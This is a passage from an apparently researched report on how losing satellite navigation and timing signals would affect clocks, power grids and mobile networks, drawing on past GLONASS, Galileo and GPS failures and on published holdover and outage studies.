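According to the GPS standard, each satellite is more than 5 degrees above the horizon for about 34% of the Earth's surface. In a simple model where *n* satellites survive in random positions, a receiver has an average of 0.34*n* satellites in view, and the binomial distribution gives the chance that enough are in view.

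| Surviving satellites | Average number in view | Chance of at least four | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.1 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 18 | 6.1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 4.1 | 62% | 99% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 11% | 92% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0% | 71% |

With all its satellites working, the real system does better than the model because its operators space the satellites to avoid gaps. In *Sensitivity of GPS Coverage to Loss of One or More Satellites*, Forden removed the six of 24 satellites whose loss would most harm coverage of Beijing. The city still had at least four satellites in view 92% of the time, or all but about two hours a day. This is close to the model's figure for 18 remaining satellites.

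An attacker would have to destroy about half of the satellites to make positioning unreliable, and nearly all of them to stop timing. With only six satellites left, a fixed receiver would still have a signal about 92% of the time, and a good local clock could keep time during the gaps. However, a receiver that picks up only one satellite cannot check that signal against another.

### Jamming from orbit

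A satellite at the height of GPS has a line of sight to about 38% of the Earth's surface, so one jammer at that height could reach several countries at once. Russian satellites have interfered with GPS over a very large area, though only for seconds at a time.

In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) searched data from 165 ground stations between January 2019 and May 2026. They found 75 days on which GPS signals weakened at the same moment over a wide area, with stations affected across Europe, Greenland and Canada. No transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could have reached all those stations.

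Researchers identified the source from 2.3 seconds of recordings made by receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim on 11 February 2026. The interference reached the two cities at slightly different times, and the difference changed as the satellite moved. Of the satellites in view, only Cosmos 2546 matched these measurements. It belongs to a group of six Russian satellites that watch for missile launches from elongated orbits. Russia launched it in 2020, so it cannot have caused the events of 2019, but on all 75 days at least one of the six was high in the sky over every affected station.

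The GPS events lasted less than 10 seconds each, and at worst the signal fell by a factor of ten relative to the noise. Receivers with a clear view of the sky can often keep working despite that. The interference mostly came during working hours on weekdays, which suggests that people were switching on a transmitter. The timing doesn't show whether they meant to disturb GPS or were using the transmitter for something else.

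An attacker would need at least four jammers to cause a worldwide outage, because each would cover less than half the planet. The jammers would have to transmit continuously at much higher power. Their signals would also reveal their locations, as those from Cosmos 2546 did, and the victim could then attack them.

Navigation satellites could in principle jam another country's signals or imitate them. SpaceNews' *America is at risk of high impact GPS jamming and spoofing* (2024) suggests that China may have built this capability into its BeiDou satellites, partly because European researchers reportedly noticed something odd in the satellites' early signals. That is weak evidence of a weapon. A false signal from orbit would, however, be more dangerous than noise, because receivers might accept it as real.

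### Losing the ground stations

GPS controllers send each satellite new predictions of its orbit and its clock's drift about once a day. With those updates, a receiver's measured distance to a satellite is normally within 7 metres of the true distance, excluding errors from the atmosphere and the receiver.

If the updates stop, the satellites keep broadcasting but their predictions go stale. The GPS standard says that every satellite will provide a usable signal for at least 14 days, by which time the distance error may reach 388 metres. Most of that comes from the satellite's clock (257 metres), small forces that change its orbit unpredictably (204 metres) and errors in the last prediction (206 metres). Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

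√(257² + 204² + 206²) ≈ 388 metres

Light covers 388 metres in 1.3 millionths of a second, so a fixed receiver that uses one satellite would have a timing error of roughly that duration. With several satellites, independent errors partly cancel. *GPS SPS Performance Analysis 2020*, a yearly check of GPS against its standard, divides the error by the square root of the number of satellites in view. Eight satellites would reduce it to about half a millionth of a second. After two weeks without ground control, GPS could misplace a driver by several streets and still supply time accurate enough for many users.

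The same analysis describes a rare test in which controllers sent no updates to a newly launched GPS III satellite from 31 July to 30 September 2020. They had marked the satellite as unhealthy so that receivers would ignore it. On day 14 its error was below 388 metres. The test covered only one satellite, though, and GPS III satellites calculate their own predictions from the last update, which older satellites cannot do.

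Some signals would degrade sooner because, on two older types of satellite, the data in newer civilian signals last only two days without updates. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) described planned satellites that could keep their accuracy for up to 180 days by exchanging data with each other, but the commitment in the 2020 standard is only 14 days.

GPS has an alternate control centre, and controllers practise switching to it, so destroying the main one would not necessarily stop the updates. An attacker would have to disable both and then wait for the errors to grow while engineers tried to restore contact. An intruder who gained control of the updates could do more harm, and much sooner, by sending the satellites false data.

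### Two failures that reached every satellite

False data can disrupt an entire satellite navigation system, as an accident in Russia's GLONASS showed. At about 21:00 UTC on 1 April 2014, every GLONASS satellite began broadcasting the wrong position for itself, with errors of up to 200 km in each coordinate. The first two satellites recovered after an hour and the last at about 07:30 the next morning, according to Beutler, Dach and colleagues in *The System*.

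Receivers had little warning because the satellites were still marking their signals as healthy. Slides by van Diggelen (2014) show position errors of up to 10 km on a combined GPS and GLONASS receiver in Seoul, and of 50 km on a GLONASS receiver in Harwich, England.

The cause was a bad upload, but accounts differ on why the repair took so long. Beutler and colleagues inferred that controllers fixed the satellites one by one as each came into view of a Russian station. Javad Ashjaee, who ran a company that made receivers, said Russian engineers had told him that one engineer uploaded the wrong software and that finding the bug caused the delay.

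The satellites' clock data were correct throughout, but a timing receiver that used the false positions could still have given the wrong time. The false orbits were tilted by about half a degree, or roughly 220 km at that distance from the Earth's centre. Most of the error was sideways as seen from the ground, but up to a quarter of it could change the apparent distance to a satellite. A fixed receiver relying on one such satellite could have been wrong by nearly 200 millionths of a second, over 100 times the GPS error limit after two weeks without updates.

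Europe's Galileo failed for longer in July 2019, even though its satellites were healthy. According to Hubert's *The July Galileo Outage*, workers mishandled new equipment during an upgrade, the system's reference clock developed a fault, and the backup was unavailable, all at the same time. De Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’* reports that an independent review also blamed faulty installation.

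Galileo's operators warned users against using the signals, and Spatial Source reported position errors of up to 500 metres. Restoring service took about a week because the control centres had lost track of the exact state of the satellites' clocks and orbits. A clock that is 3 billionths of a second slow looks much like a satellite that is a metre farther away, and engineers can tell the two apart only by tracking the satellite for a while.

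GPS has had no comparable outage since it became fully operational in 1995, though a timing error in 2016 disrupted some of its users. The GLONASS and Galileo failures are the best evidence that one fault on the ground can take down a whole system in peacetime. They are weaker evidence for how long an outage caused by an attack would last. Even with working control centres and nobody trying to stop them, engineers needed between 11 hours and a week to restore service in 2014 and 2019.

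### Would the other systems fill the gap?

Four separate systems should give users good protection against losing one. Most modern phones can use several, and many owners would hardly notice losing Galileo. Older equipment is more exposed. SpaceNews reported in July 2021 that many infrastructure networks still had receivers that could only use GPS, and that newer receivers often relied mainly on GPS, so nobody could be sure how they would behave if it was unavailable for hours.

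The GLONASS failure shows why this is a reasonable worry. In *Effects of the April 1st, 2014 GLONASS Outage on GNSS Receivers*, Berglund, Blume and colleagues (2014) examined 316 stations that were using GLONASS at the time. Receivers at 41% of the stations had trouble tracking GLONASS. Those at 21% also had trouble tracking GPS, which was working normally, probably because their software failed to reject the false GLONASS data.

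Some receivers' clocks also went wrong, and one stayed wrong until somebody restarted it. Most stations with a better external clock kept tracking both systems. In a network in New Zealand, the receivers recovered as soon as the operators stopped them from using GLONASS. A second system is useful only if the receiver can detect which one is faulty. Manufacturers have had 12 years since then to improve this.

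Jamming is harder to escape by switching systems, because GPS, Galileo and BeiDou all broadcast civilian signals centred on the same frequency. BeiDou also broadcasts on other frequencies, but on 11 February 2026 Clements and colleagues observed interference that affected GPS first and then a separate BeiDou frequency.

A war might spare some systems, because an attacker would normally want to keep its own and would gain little by attacking a neutral country's. Leaked American documents suggest that China would almost certainly jam GPS in a war over Taiwan, according to the RNT Foundation's *‘China will take out space in Taiwan conflict’* (2023). The United States would then have a strong reason to attack BeiDou, which Chinese forces use. Galileo might survive if Europe stayed out of the war, unless one side feared that the other would use it instead.

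Losing all four systems at once would probably require a war between several major powers, or an attacker that didn't mind losing its own service. China may come closest to being such an attacker, because it also has ground transmitters that provide navigation and time.

### Regional jamming

Jamming is common today, but its effects are much more limited than a worldwide outage. In 2024, up to 38% of European air traffic flew through regions with regular interference, according to Eurocontrol figures in Parolini (2026), *The Hidden Load-Bearer*. Finland recorded about 2,800 cases that year, and Poland more than 2,700 in January 2025 alone.

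An instrument on the International Space Station detected a powerful jammer in Syria that had been active since 2017. *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring* (2020) located it to within 1 km. Secure World Foundation says jamming has since increased in Iran too.

The Earth's curvature limits the range of a jammer on the ground. A receiver at height *h* has a line of sight to the ground out to a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. For an airliner at 10 km, that is about 360 km, so one jammer can disturb flights over an area larger than Germany. But if the jammer and a phone mast's receiver are each 30 metres up, the Earth blocks the signal beyond about 40 km. Covering all the world's land at that range would take roughly 30,000 jammers.

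This is why jamming can affect pilots around the Baltic thousands of times a year while most receivers on the ground keep their signal. It also makes regional jamming a poor guide to the effects of a worldwide outage, because a network that loses satellite time at a few sites can often get it from its other sites.

### Navigation from low orbit

Debris in low orbit may eventually threaten satellite timing. Xona Space Systems, an American company, is developing a navigation network in low Earth orbit, and the RNT Foundation says China already has navigation satellites there. Signals from low orbit can arrive stronger, which makes them harder to jam. A satellite at 1,000 km is 20 times closer than a GPS satellite to a receiver directly below it. With the same transmitter and antenna, its signal would arrive 400 times as strong, although it would lose some of that advantage by spreading its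 beam over a wider angle.

But each satellite at that height covers only about 7% of the Earth, so a global service needs many more satellites, and debris there can last for a thousand years. Users who relied on such a network for time would face a risk from collisions in low orbit that GPS users do not.

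## How long can clocks on the ground keep time without satellites?

A clock that loses its satellite signal can stay accurate enough for from about a second to many months, depending on how good the clock is and how much error its users can tolerate. Many phone networks and grid sensors need the time to within a few microseconds (millionths of a second, or µs). An ordinary computer clock drifts that far in seconds, while a good caesium clock takes months.

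### From the national laboratory to the phone mast

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, calculates the world's reference time, Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), as a weighted average of atomic clocks around the world. It publishes the result afterwards, so no clock shows UTC directly. In December 2019 the average included 414 clocks in 82 laboratories, according to *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems on the Global Positioning System* (Lombardi, 2021). Each laboratory also runs its own physical version of UTC, often correct to within a few billionths of a second.

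The US Naval Observatory provides GPS's link to UTC. The satellites run on GPS's internal time and broadcast the small difference between it and UTC, which receivers apply as a correction. Most receivers can then give UTC to within 1 µs without calibration.

The last link is an oscillator on the ground, usually a quartz crystal. A circuit compares it with the satellite signal and adjusts its frequency until the two agree. When the signal disappears, the oscillator runs without it, though some models continue to correct the frequency based on the oscillator's past behaviour.

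Many clocks without an antenna depend on GPS too. When Lombardi searched a database of public internet time servers in January 2020, 185 of the 191 active ones took their time from GPS. The other six took it from phone base stations, which got it from GPS.

A windstorm cut mains power on 17 December 2025 to the laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, where the US standards institute NIST keeps its version of UTC, according to Tom's Hardware's *NIST warns several of its Internet Time Service servers may be inaccurate*. In its first notice, NIST (2025) said it planned to switch off the internet time servers there to avoid spreading incorrect time.

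A backup generator ran for two days and then failed, leaving the laboratory on batteries for about two hours. According to NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025), the batteries kept all the clocks running, and the laboratory's time was probably off by less than 5 µs. A news report quoted in RNT Foundation's *NIST Loses Time* (2025) put the error at 4.8 µs. Even a mediocre caesium clock would gain or lose only about 0.4 µs in four days, so the error probably came from the equipment that measures or distributes the time, some of which lost power.

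The error was about 5,000 times larger than normal, and Patla (2025), in *NIST station missing data*, warned other laboratories not to treat the data from 20 and 21 December as NIST's time. But few users could have noticed, because sending time over the internet typically adds about 1,000 µs of uncertainty, and NIST's most popular precise service switched automatically to clocks at another site. GPS users were unaffected because GPS follows the Naval Observatory's time.

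A less protected site had a worse failure that month. On 6 December, the single caesium clock behind NIST's internet servers in Gaithersburg, Maryland, jumped by about 10 milliseconds, according to a notice quoted in FeedBagel's *NIST Gaithersburg Atomic Clock Failure Causes -10ms Time Step* (2025). That was about 2,000 times the error at Boulder.

### Frequency, phase and time of day

Two clocks agree on frequency if they tick at the same rate. They agree on phase if they tick at the same instants, and on time of day if they also give each tick the same date and time.

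Older digital phone lines need only frequency. They sample each call 8,000 times a second, or once every 125 µs. If one network's clock is fast by 1 part in 10¹¹ and another's is slow by the same amount, they drift apart by one sample in 72 days, and that slip causes a noisy or dropped call.

Many newer mobile networks alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequency. Neighbouring masts have to switch at the same time, or one will transmit while the other is receiving, so these networks need phase synchronisation. Financial firms need time of day to show which order came first.

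A phasor measurement unit (PMU), which measures the angles of a power grid's voltage and current, needs both phase and time of day. The angles are meaningful only if PMUs hundreds of kilometres apart measure them at the same instant, and a control centre uses the time stamps to match the measurements.

After a clock loses its satellite signal, its frequency may stay accurate enough for months while its phase error grows every day. The clock can therefore remain usable for people who need only accurate frequency long after its phase error has become too large for others.

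### The arithmetic of holdover

If a clock runs alone for a time *t*, its error is approximately

error = *x₀* + *yt* + ½*Dt*²

Here *x₀* is the error at the start, *y* is the frequency offset and *D* is the rate at which the frequency itself drifts.

A clock that runs fast by 1 part in 10¹¹ gains 0.86 µs a day (10⁻¹¹ × 86,400 seconds). If the allowed error is 1.5 µs, the clock exceeds it in under two days. A starting error of 0.1 µs would shorten that time by about three hours. With an offset of 1 part in 10¹³, the clock would stay within the limit for about 170 days.

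If the better clock's frequency also drifts by 1 part in 10¹³ every day, its error passes 1.5 µs in less than 18 days instead of 170. The error from drift grows with the square of time, so where drift is the main source of error, making the drift 100 times smaller extends holdover only tenfold.

Lombardi reports that a rubidium clock stayed within 1 µs for about 73 hours after its antenna was disconnected, but its error reached 5 µs after about 110 hours. Steady drift alone would have produced an error of only about 2.3 µs by then. The steady-drift formula leaves out temperature changes and random frequency variations, so it's better for comparing clocks than for predicting when one will fail.

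### Quartz, rubidium and caesium

Temperature changes the frequency of a quartz crystal, so better quartz clocks keep the crystal in a small oven. A rubidium clock locks its crystal to a microwave frequency that rubidium atoms absorb, but that frequency shifts slowly as the device ages. A caesium clock uses the atom that defines the second, and the clock hardly drifts. The prices below are approximate.

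| Clock | Typical error gained per day alone | Price | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quartz | Up to about half a second | A few dollars or less | Watches, computers |
| Quartz in an oven | 1 to 100 µs | Hundreds of dollars | Phone masts, substations |
| Rubidium | Under 1 µs soon after steering by GPS; tens of µs much later | Thousands of dollars | Phone networks, some data centres |
| Caesium | 0.001 to 0.1 µs | Tens of thousands of dollars | National laboratories, a few network hubs |

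Lombardi describes a caesium clock that stayed within 0.3 µs for about eight months. A few hundred thousand such clocks would solve much of the holdover problem, but they cost too much, take up too much space and need too much maintenance to be installed on every mast.

It is harder to establish how long the installed clocks would last. According to a US Homeland Security table in Caverly (2011), *GPS Critical Infrastructure*, the weakest clocks in communications would last at least 24 hours, those in electric power one hour, and those in banking between about 15 minutes and 1.7 hours. These figures are 15 years old, and each depends on the accuracy the sector needed.

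The standard for CDMA, an older type of mobile network, requires a base station to stay within 10 µs of the correct time for at least eight hours without its time source. A clock that barely met this requirement would be off by more than 1.5 µs after about one hour if its frequency were wrong by a constant amount, or after about three hours if its frequency drifted steadily.

Jamming may also disturb clocks more than unplugging an antenna does. In *Global Positioning System Timing Criticality Assessment*, Carroll and Montgomery describe tests at White Sands Missile Range in 2007 in which the frequency of quartz and rubidium clocks would have strayed by more than 1 part in 10¹¹ within an hour every time. One possible reason is that, as the signal weakens, the receiver sends the clock bad corrections before it stops using the signal.

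In January 2007 the US Navy accidentally jammed GPS in San Diego harbour for about two hours. Reports of trouble began within 30 minutes. The outage affected phone switches and mobile phones and shut down a naval hospital's paging system. Failures this soon don't fit well with 24 hours of holdover. Some of the equipment presumably had weaker clocks than the table assumed, or responded badly to the jamming.

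### How accurate each service needs to be

Most of the limits below come from standards and rules that Lombardi collected. The last two columns show how long two clocks would stay within each limit if they started exactly on time and their rates stayed constant. One clock's rate is off by 1 part in 10¹¹, like that of a well-steered rubidium clock, and the other's is off by 1 part in a million, like that of a good ordinary quartz clock.

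| Service | Limit | Who sets it | Off by 1 part in 10¹¹ | Off by 1 part in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4G masts that send and receive by turns, small cells | 3 µs apart, so 1.5 µs each | 3GPP, the mobile standards body | 1.7 days | 1.5 seconds |
| The same, large cells | 10 µs apart, so 5 µs each | 3GPP | 6 days | 5 seconds |
| PMUs | 2.6 µs recommended; 26 µs uses up the whole error allowance | IEEE, the engineers' institute | 3 days; 31 days | 2.6 seconds; 26 seconds |
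| Locating faults on power lines | 0.1 to 1.7 µs | Industry guidance | 3 hours to 2 days | Under 2 seconds |
| Time stamps from line-protection relays | 2,000 µs | NERC, the North American grid regulator | 6 years | 33 minutes |
| High-frequency trading, EU | 100 µs | MiFID II rules | 116 days | 100 seconds |
| Other automated trading, EU | 1,000 µs | MiFID II rules | 3 years | 17 minutes |
| Automated orders, US | 50,000 µs | FINRA, the brokers' regulator | Over a century | 14 hours |
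| Internet servers | Tens of thousands of µs | No general rule | Decades | Hours |

The long times show only that these users don't need satellites if they have a decent clock, not that a clock can be expected to run on its own for a century.

The standard allows PMUs a total measurement error of 1%, and an angle error of 0.573 degrees alone reaches that limit. On a 60 Hz grid, where one cycle lasts 16,667 µs, that angle corresponds to a timing error of 26.5 µs. The standard recommends a time source at least ten times more accurate than this, to leave room for other errors.

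The limit for locating power-line faults depends on how precise the location must be. A fault sends pulses towards both ends of the line at nearly the speed of light, and clocks there record when they arrive. According to Goldstein (2018), in *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems*, a timing error of 1.7 µs leaves an uncertainty of about 500 metres. Lombardi cites a stricter figure of 0.1 µs.

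Many limits are close to 1 µs because, as Lombardi points out, engineers often based their specifications on what GPS could easily supply.

### The GPS error of January 2016

On 25 January 2016 the US Air Force retired SVN 23, the oldest GPS satellite, launched in 1990. Its removal triggered a bug in the ground software that put thousands of clocks out by about 13 µs.

The correction from GPS time to UTC has two main parts, an offset and a rate of change, both tied to a reference date. Curry (2016) reports in *SVN 23* that the software used the oldest satellite to find the date. Nobody had removed SVN 23 from the software's list, and the date fell back to the start of GPS time in January 1980. The software then calculated what the offset would have been 36 years earlier.

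The numbers support this explanation. At the broadcast rate of about 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds per second, the offset would reach 14.1 µs over 36 years. The flawed offset was 13.7 µs, and rounding of the broadcast rate is enough to explain the difference.

The size of the error then varied between receivers. The week count in the satellite message returns to zero every 256 weeks, so receivers took the date to be 11 May 2014. Those that applied the rate over the 625 days since then were wrong by 13.0 µs, and those that ignored it were wrong by 13.7 µs.

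Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues report in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly of 25-26 January 2016* that the first satellite began broadcasting the bad data at 23:26 UTC on 25 January. The error spread to more satellites with the daily updates, and controllers learned of it only when users complained. By the time the Air Force verified the problem at 07:49 the next morning, 15 satellites, half the fleet, had broadcast the bad data. Controllers corrected the first satellite at 11:43 and the last at 13:11, nearly 14 hours after the error began.

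Navigation kept working because it uses only GPS's internal time. Timing receivers could also have avoided the error. Kovach and colleagues found that at least one satellite with correct data was always in view from every place on Earth, and that the bad data had a date so old that receivers following the specification would have rejected it. Many receivers did reject it, but Yao, Lombardi and colleagues (2017) estimate in *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* that many thousands of clocks were wrong.

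The effect on communications operators depended on what backup they had. GPS World's *Research Online* reports that one support company handled nearly 5,000 alarms over four days. According to Curry, one of its customers was an international phone company where about 40 pieces of equipment went into holdover because they had no other time source. A British mobile operator with rubidium clocks and backup feeds had no trouble. The error also disturbed digital radio in Britain, and SpaceNews reports that it affected police and emergency communications equipment in parts of North America for hours.

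SpaceNews also mentions anomalies in power grids, but these seem to have been minor. In *An update on recent GPS timing issues*, Dagle (2016) found only alarms about lost synchronization, with no significant effect on measurements or operations. At 60 Hz, a 13 µs timing error is a phase error of 0.28 degrees, about half of what the PMU standard allows, but it is more than four times the 3 µs that the 4G standard allows between small cells.

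### Why a wrong signal can do more harm than none

When a signal disappears, the receiver can raise an alarm and put its clock into holdover. The clock starts out almost correct and drifts slowly. A rubidium clock like the one Lombardi tested would have drifted by less than 1 µs throughout the 2016 error. Clocks that followed the satellites were wrong by 13 µs as soon as they applied the bad data, and not every receiver raised an alarm.

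A false signal can also make holdover less accurate, because the circuit that normally corrects the oscillator will steer it towards the wrong time. If the circuit has changed the oscillator's frequency by 1 part in a billion before an operator notices and disconnects the antenna, the clock will then gain or lose 86 µs a day, even though its hardware is not faulty.

Disagreement between clocks can matter more than the size of their error. If the clocks at every mast in a phone network were wrong by the same 13 µs, the masts would still switch between sending and receiving together. In 2016 some receivers accepted the bad data and others rejected it, even when they were of the same design. This disrupted digital radio, because neighbouring transmitters share a frequency and interfere with each other if their clocks disagree.

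Grid operators have seen the effects of much larger timing errors during leap seconds, which timekeepers occasionally add to UTC to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. GPS worked correctly during the leap second of June 2015, but many clocks and PMUs added the second at the wrong time or not at all. *Leap Second Effects on Synchrophasor Systems* (Silverstein, 2016) reports that NIST tested eight PMUs and none handled the leap second correctly.

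One utility in Silverstein's survey saw a phase angle jump by 8.5 degrees, apparently because the software that collected its PMU data could not store the extra second. If the grid ran at exactly 60 Hz, a one-second error would span 60 whole cycles and leave the phase angle unchanged, but a frequency only 0.024 Hz away from that is enough to produce the shift. Another utility lost the data from two PMUs, took four hours to get everything working again, and disconnected two lines to neighbouring grids as a precaution.

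In these cases people could decide whether to believe the data, but an automatic system might act on a false angle before anyone checked it. *Time Synchronization in the Electric Power System* (2017), by NASPI, a North American group of utilities and researchers, therefore advised against using PMUs for automatic control until their timing was more trustworthy.

Once operators identify a false signal, they can disconnect it and use another source, if they have one. If all the satellite signals were lost, they couldn't do that, and holdover would protect them only until their clocks drifted too far, which could happen within hours for many phone masts.

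## What would happen to phone and data networks?

If all satellite time signals vanished, people would probably lose fast mobile data first and phone calls later, while most home broadband kept working. Experts disagree about how long calls would last. For *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, a 2019 study sponsored by NIST, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues asked telecom specialists about a 30-day outage. One expected mobile networks to fail completely after about two weeks, but several others thought some service, most likely voice and text, would last the month.

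### Why masts need a shared clock

Mobile networks have two ways to keep a phone's signals and a mast's signals from interfering with each other. In frequency-division duplex (FDD), the phone sends on one frequency and the mast on another. In time-division duplex (TDD), both use the same frequency and take turns, switching hundreds of times a second.

TDD works only if neighbouring masts switch together, because a mast whose clock runs late would still be transmitting when its neighbour starts to receive. A phone transmits at about 0.2 watts and a large 5G mast at 100 watts or more, so from the same distance the mast's signal is at least 500 times as strong. The mast also has a bigger antenna and a clear path over the rooftops. A short pause at each switch absorbs small errors, but as the clocks drift further apart, the overlap spoils more of each receiving period. Phones then have to resend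 the lost data, which takes up more of the remaining capacity.

In an FDD network, masts don't receive on the frequencies their neighbours transmit on, so the same drift does much less harm. Basic service needs a stable frequency. For GSM, the most widespread 2G system, NIST gives a limit of 50 parts per billion and says that masts do not have to be synchronised in time. A crystal whose frequency shifts by half a part per billion a day would take 100 days to reach that limit.

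FDD networks still use shared time for some features, such as letting a phone at the edge of two cells receive data from both masts. *GPS Vulnerabilities and Implications for Telecom* (2013), a set of slides from the American telecom standards body ATIS, lists interference and dropped calls among the effects of lost timing on 4G FDD networks, and colliding data packets among the effects on 4G TDD networks.

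Most 4G in America and Europe is FDD, but the bands that make 5G fast are TDD almost everywhere.

| Region | 4G | 5G |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly FDD | TDD at 2.5 GHz and 3.45 to 3.98 GHz; FDD below 1 GHz |
| Europe | Mostly FDD | TDD at 3.4 to 3.8 GHz; FDD at 700 MHz |
| China | Both; China Mobile relies heavily on TDD | TDD at 2.6 and 3.5 GHz; FDD at 700 MHz and 2.1 GHz |
| India | Both | TDD at 3.3 to 3.67 GHz; some FDD at 700 MHz |
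| Japan and South Korea | Mostly FDD, with some TDD in Japan | Mostly TDD, around 3.5 GHz |

A TDD channel in these 5G bands can be 100 MHz wide, while a single 4G channel is at most 20 MHz. If the TDD bands failed, phones would crowd onto the narrower FDD bands. They would have fewer networks to fall back on than in 2019, because the big American operators have since closed their 3G networks.

### Getting time through the fibre

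A mast that loses its satellite signal first relies on its own oscillator. If it has a suitable fibre link, it can also get the time from a better clock in the core of the network. The core clock sends a message at time *T₁*, and the mast receives it at *T₂* by its own clock. The mast replies at *T₃*, and the reply reaches the core at *T₄*. If both trips take equally long, the mast's clock is fast by

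((*T₂* − *T₁*) − (*T₄* − *T₃*)) / 2

If the outward and return trips take different times, the result is wrong by half the difference. Light takes about 5 µs to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a return route only 600 metres longer than the outward one causes an error of 1.5 µs, which is the entire error allowed for a mast in a network of small TDD cells.

Engineers can correct for this error. Nokia's *Timing and synchronization options to support 5G* describes a method in which the mast measures the error while it still has satellite time, then subtracts it after the signal disappears. The correction applies only to the route in use when the mast measured the error. If a repair or power cut changes that route, the mast needs satellite time or another reference to measure the error again.

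The core clock also has to work without satellites. O'Connor and colleagues did not count time sent over fibre as an alternative to GPS, because the clocks that supplied it usually got their own time from GPS. Caesium clocks can remove that dependence. Colard, who works for the clock maker Microchip, writes that the best core clocks with caesium backup stay accurate to within 0.1 µs for 14 days or more.

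A mobile network with caesium clocks at its core and good fibre to every mast could keep working through a satellite timing outage of several months. If two such clocks each drift by 0.01 µs a day in opposite directions, they take 150 days to end up 3 µs apart, which is the limit for small TDD cells. Competing operators would also have to keep their core clocks in step, since TDD networks on adjacent channels can interfere with each other.

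Some engineers have wanted for years to build networks that rely less on navigation satellites. Imlau (2021), in *Resilience for Timing & Synchronisation Networks*, recommended strongly limiting their use. Meyer (2025), in *ATIS Response to FCC Notice of Inquiry*, wrote that the American industry still needed to move beyond its reliance on GPS.

### From the first hours to the first month

Most calls would show no obvious change in the first few hours. Map apps would stop getting new positions from satellites, and masts would keep time with their own oscillators. The TDD masts with the least stable clocks would start interfering with their neighbours. Operators could switch off the TDD signal at those masts, which would protect the neighbours but reduce capacity. They could also give neighbouring masts different channels, but dividing a band into three would leave each mast with at most a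 third of it.

How long a mast keeps working without satellite timing depends on the type of network, according to a 2010 table by Curry that O'Connor and colleagues reproduce. With a good quartz clock, an FDD mast works normally for at least three hours and fails between three days and three weeks. A TDD mast with the same clock may have trouble within three hours and fails within three days. With time over fibre as a backup, the TDD mast works for years.

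Curry's figures for masts without that backup may be too pessimistic. They show a TDD mast lasting no longer with a good rubidium clock than with a good quartz one, although the rubidium clock that Lombardi tested stayed within 1 µs for about three days. The FDD figures also look short for a service that mainly needs a stable frequency.

The specialists in the 2019 study broadly agreed that most masts could run for 24 hours without trouble. All of them expected worse service after 48 hours, with slower data, frozen video and dropped calls. Handovers, in which one mast passes a moving phone to the next, would increasingly fail. Eventually people would have to stand still to keep a connection, and then mobile service would stop altogether.

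Seven of the specialists described the month in enough detail for O'Connor and colleagues to draw a curve for each and average them. The study reports the results as daily losses, based on normal mobile revenue of $552 million a day. Subtracting each day's loss from that revenue, then dividing by the revenue, gives the share of normal service that remains. The outer columns are one standard deviation from the average.

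| Day of outage | Optimistic | Average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 93% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 89% | 74% |
| 4 | 93% | 60% | 27% |
| 7 | 82% | 53% | 25% |
| 14 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 30 | 47% | 22% | 0% |

These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The pessimistic figure for day 30 is slightly below zero, which is impossible and shows how little a standard deviation means with only seven opinions. The largest group of interviewees came from private companies, mostly makers of timing and GPS equipment, which have a reason to stress the danger. Current employees of network operators declined or ignored interview requests.

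The study also assumed that American 4G was mostly FDD, which was reasonable in 2019. TDD now carries much of the fast data traffic, so the first few days could be worse than the estimates in the average column.

### What the operators say

In 2008, network operators described their backups for GPS timing to the White House through NSTAC, an industry committee that advises the US president. NSTAC's *Commercial Communications Reliance on the Global Positioning System (GPS)* lists caesium clocks at critical sites. Other sites in the wired network have rubidium clocks, which can replace GPS timing for about 30 days, or quartz clocks, which can do so for seven to ten. Operators could also take timing from another company's network or reconfigure equipment by hand.

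The committee and the later interviewees agree that masts would keep working for at least 24 hours, and that handovers would then begin to fail. They disagree about what would happen next. The committee expected service to worsen gradually, with little chance that one failure would set off others, because companies used GPS in many different ways at many separate sites. It also expected engineers to start adjusting the network before the automatic backups ran out. People could still start calls after handovers failed, but their connection to the mast would eventually fail too.

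Operators know their own equipment, but they also had a reason to reassure the government. The committee acknowledged that no exercise had simulated a long outage across all industries. Even for the wired parts of mobile networks, operators' estimates ranged from five days to more than 30. The report also dates from 2008, and the American networks whose handovers it describes used CDMA, which the main operators have since shut down.

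American networks have also become denser. O'Connor and colleagues cite 308,334 mobile sites at the end of 2016, and Gerst (2025), testifying for the wireless industry, gave more than 447,000. Gerst presented their overlapping coverage as a strength in disasters. Overlap does help when a storm knocks out some masts, but it would help much less if every mast lost its time source at once, and in a TDD band the nearest masts would cause the most interference.

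Recent filings show that the telecom industry takes the loss of satellite timing seriously, but they don't settle how long phone masts would keep working without it. In March 2025 the US telecom regulator, the FCC, opened an inquiry into alternatives to GPS with *Promoting the Development of Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Technologies and Solutions* (2025). Equipment makers replied in TIA's *Comments of the Telecommunications Industry Association* (2025) that networks would "eventually lose synchronization" without satellite timing, but did not say how many days this would take. Young (2025) told the FCC in *Ex Parte, WT Docket No. 25-110* that ATIS had finished a report on backup timing for 5G, including clocks that could keep a network synchronized during a long outage.

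The inquiry had still not led to proposed rules about 18 months after it opened. RBR's *Wireless Infrastructure Association Signals Support of GPS Alternatives* reports that the trade group for mast owners was urging the regulator to propose some. Feld told Congress in June that no alternative was as widely available as GPS (*Testimony of Harold Feld*, 2026).

A prediction of complete failure after two weeks therefore looks too pessimistic for networks with FDD bands, which mainly need a stable frequency. Operators could turn off the features that need more. Fast data in the TDD bands is much more fragile, and could fail within hours or days wherever masts don't receive an independent time signal over fibre.

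### Fixed internet

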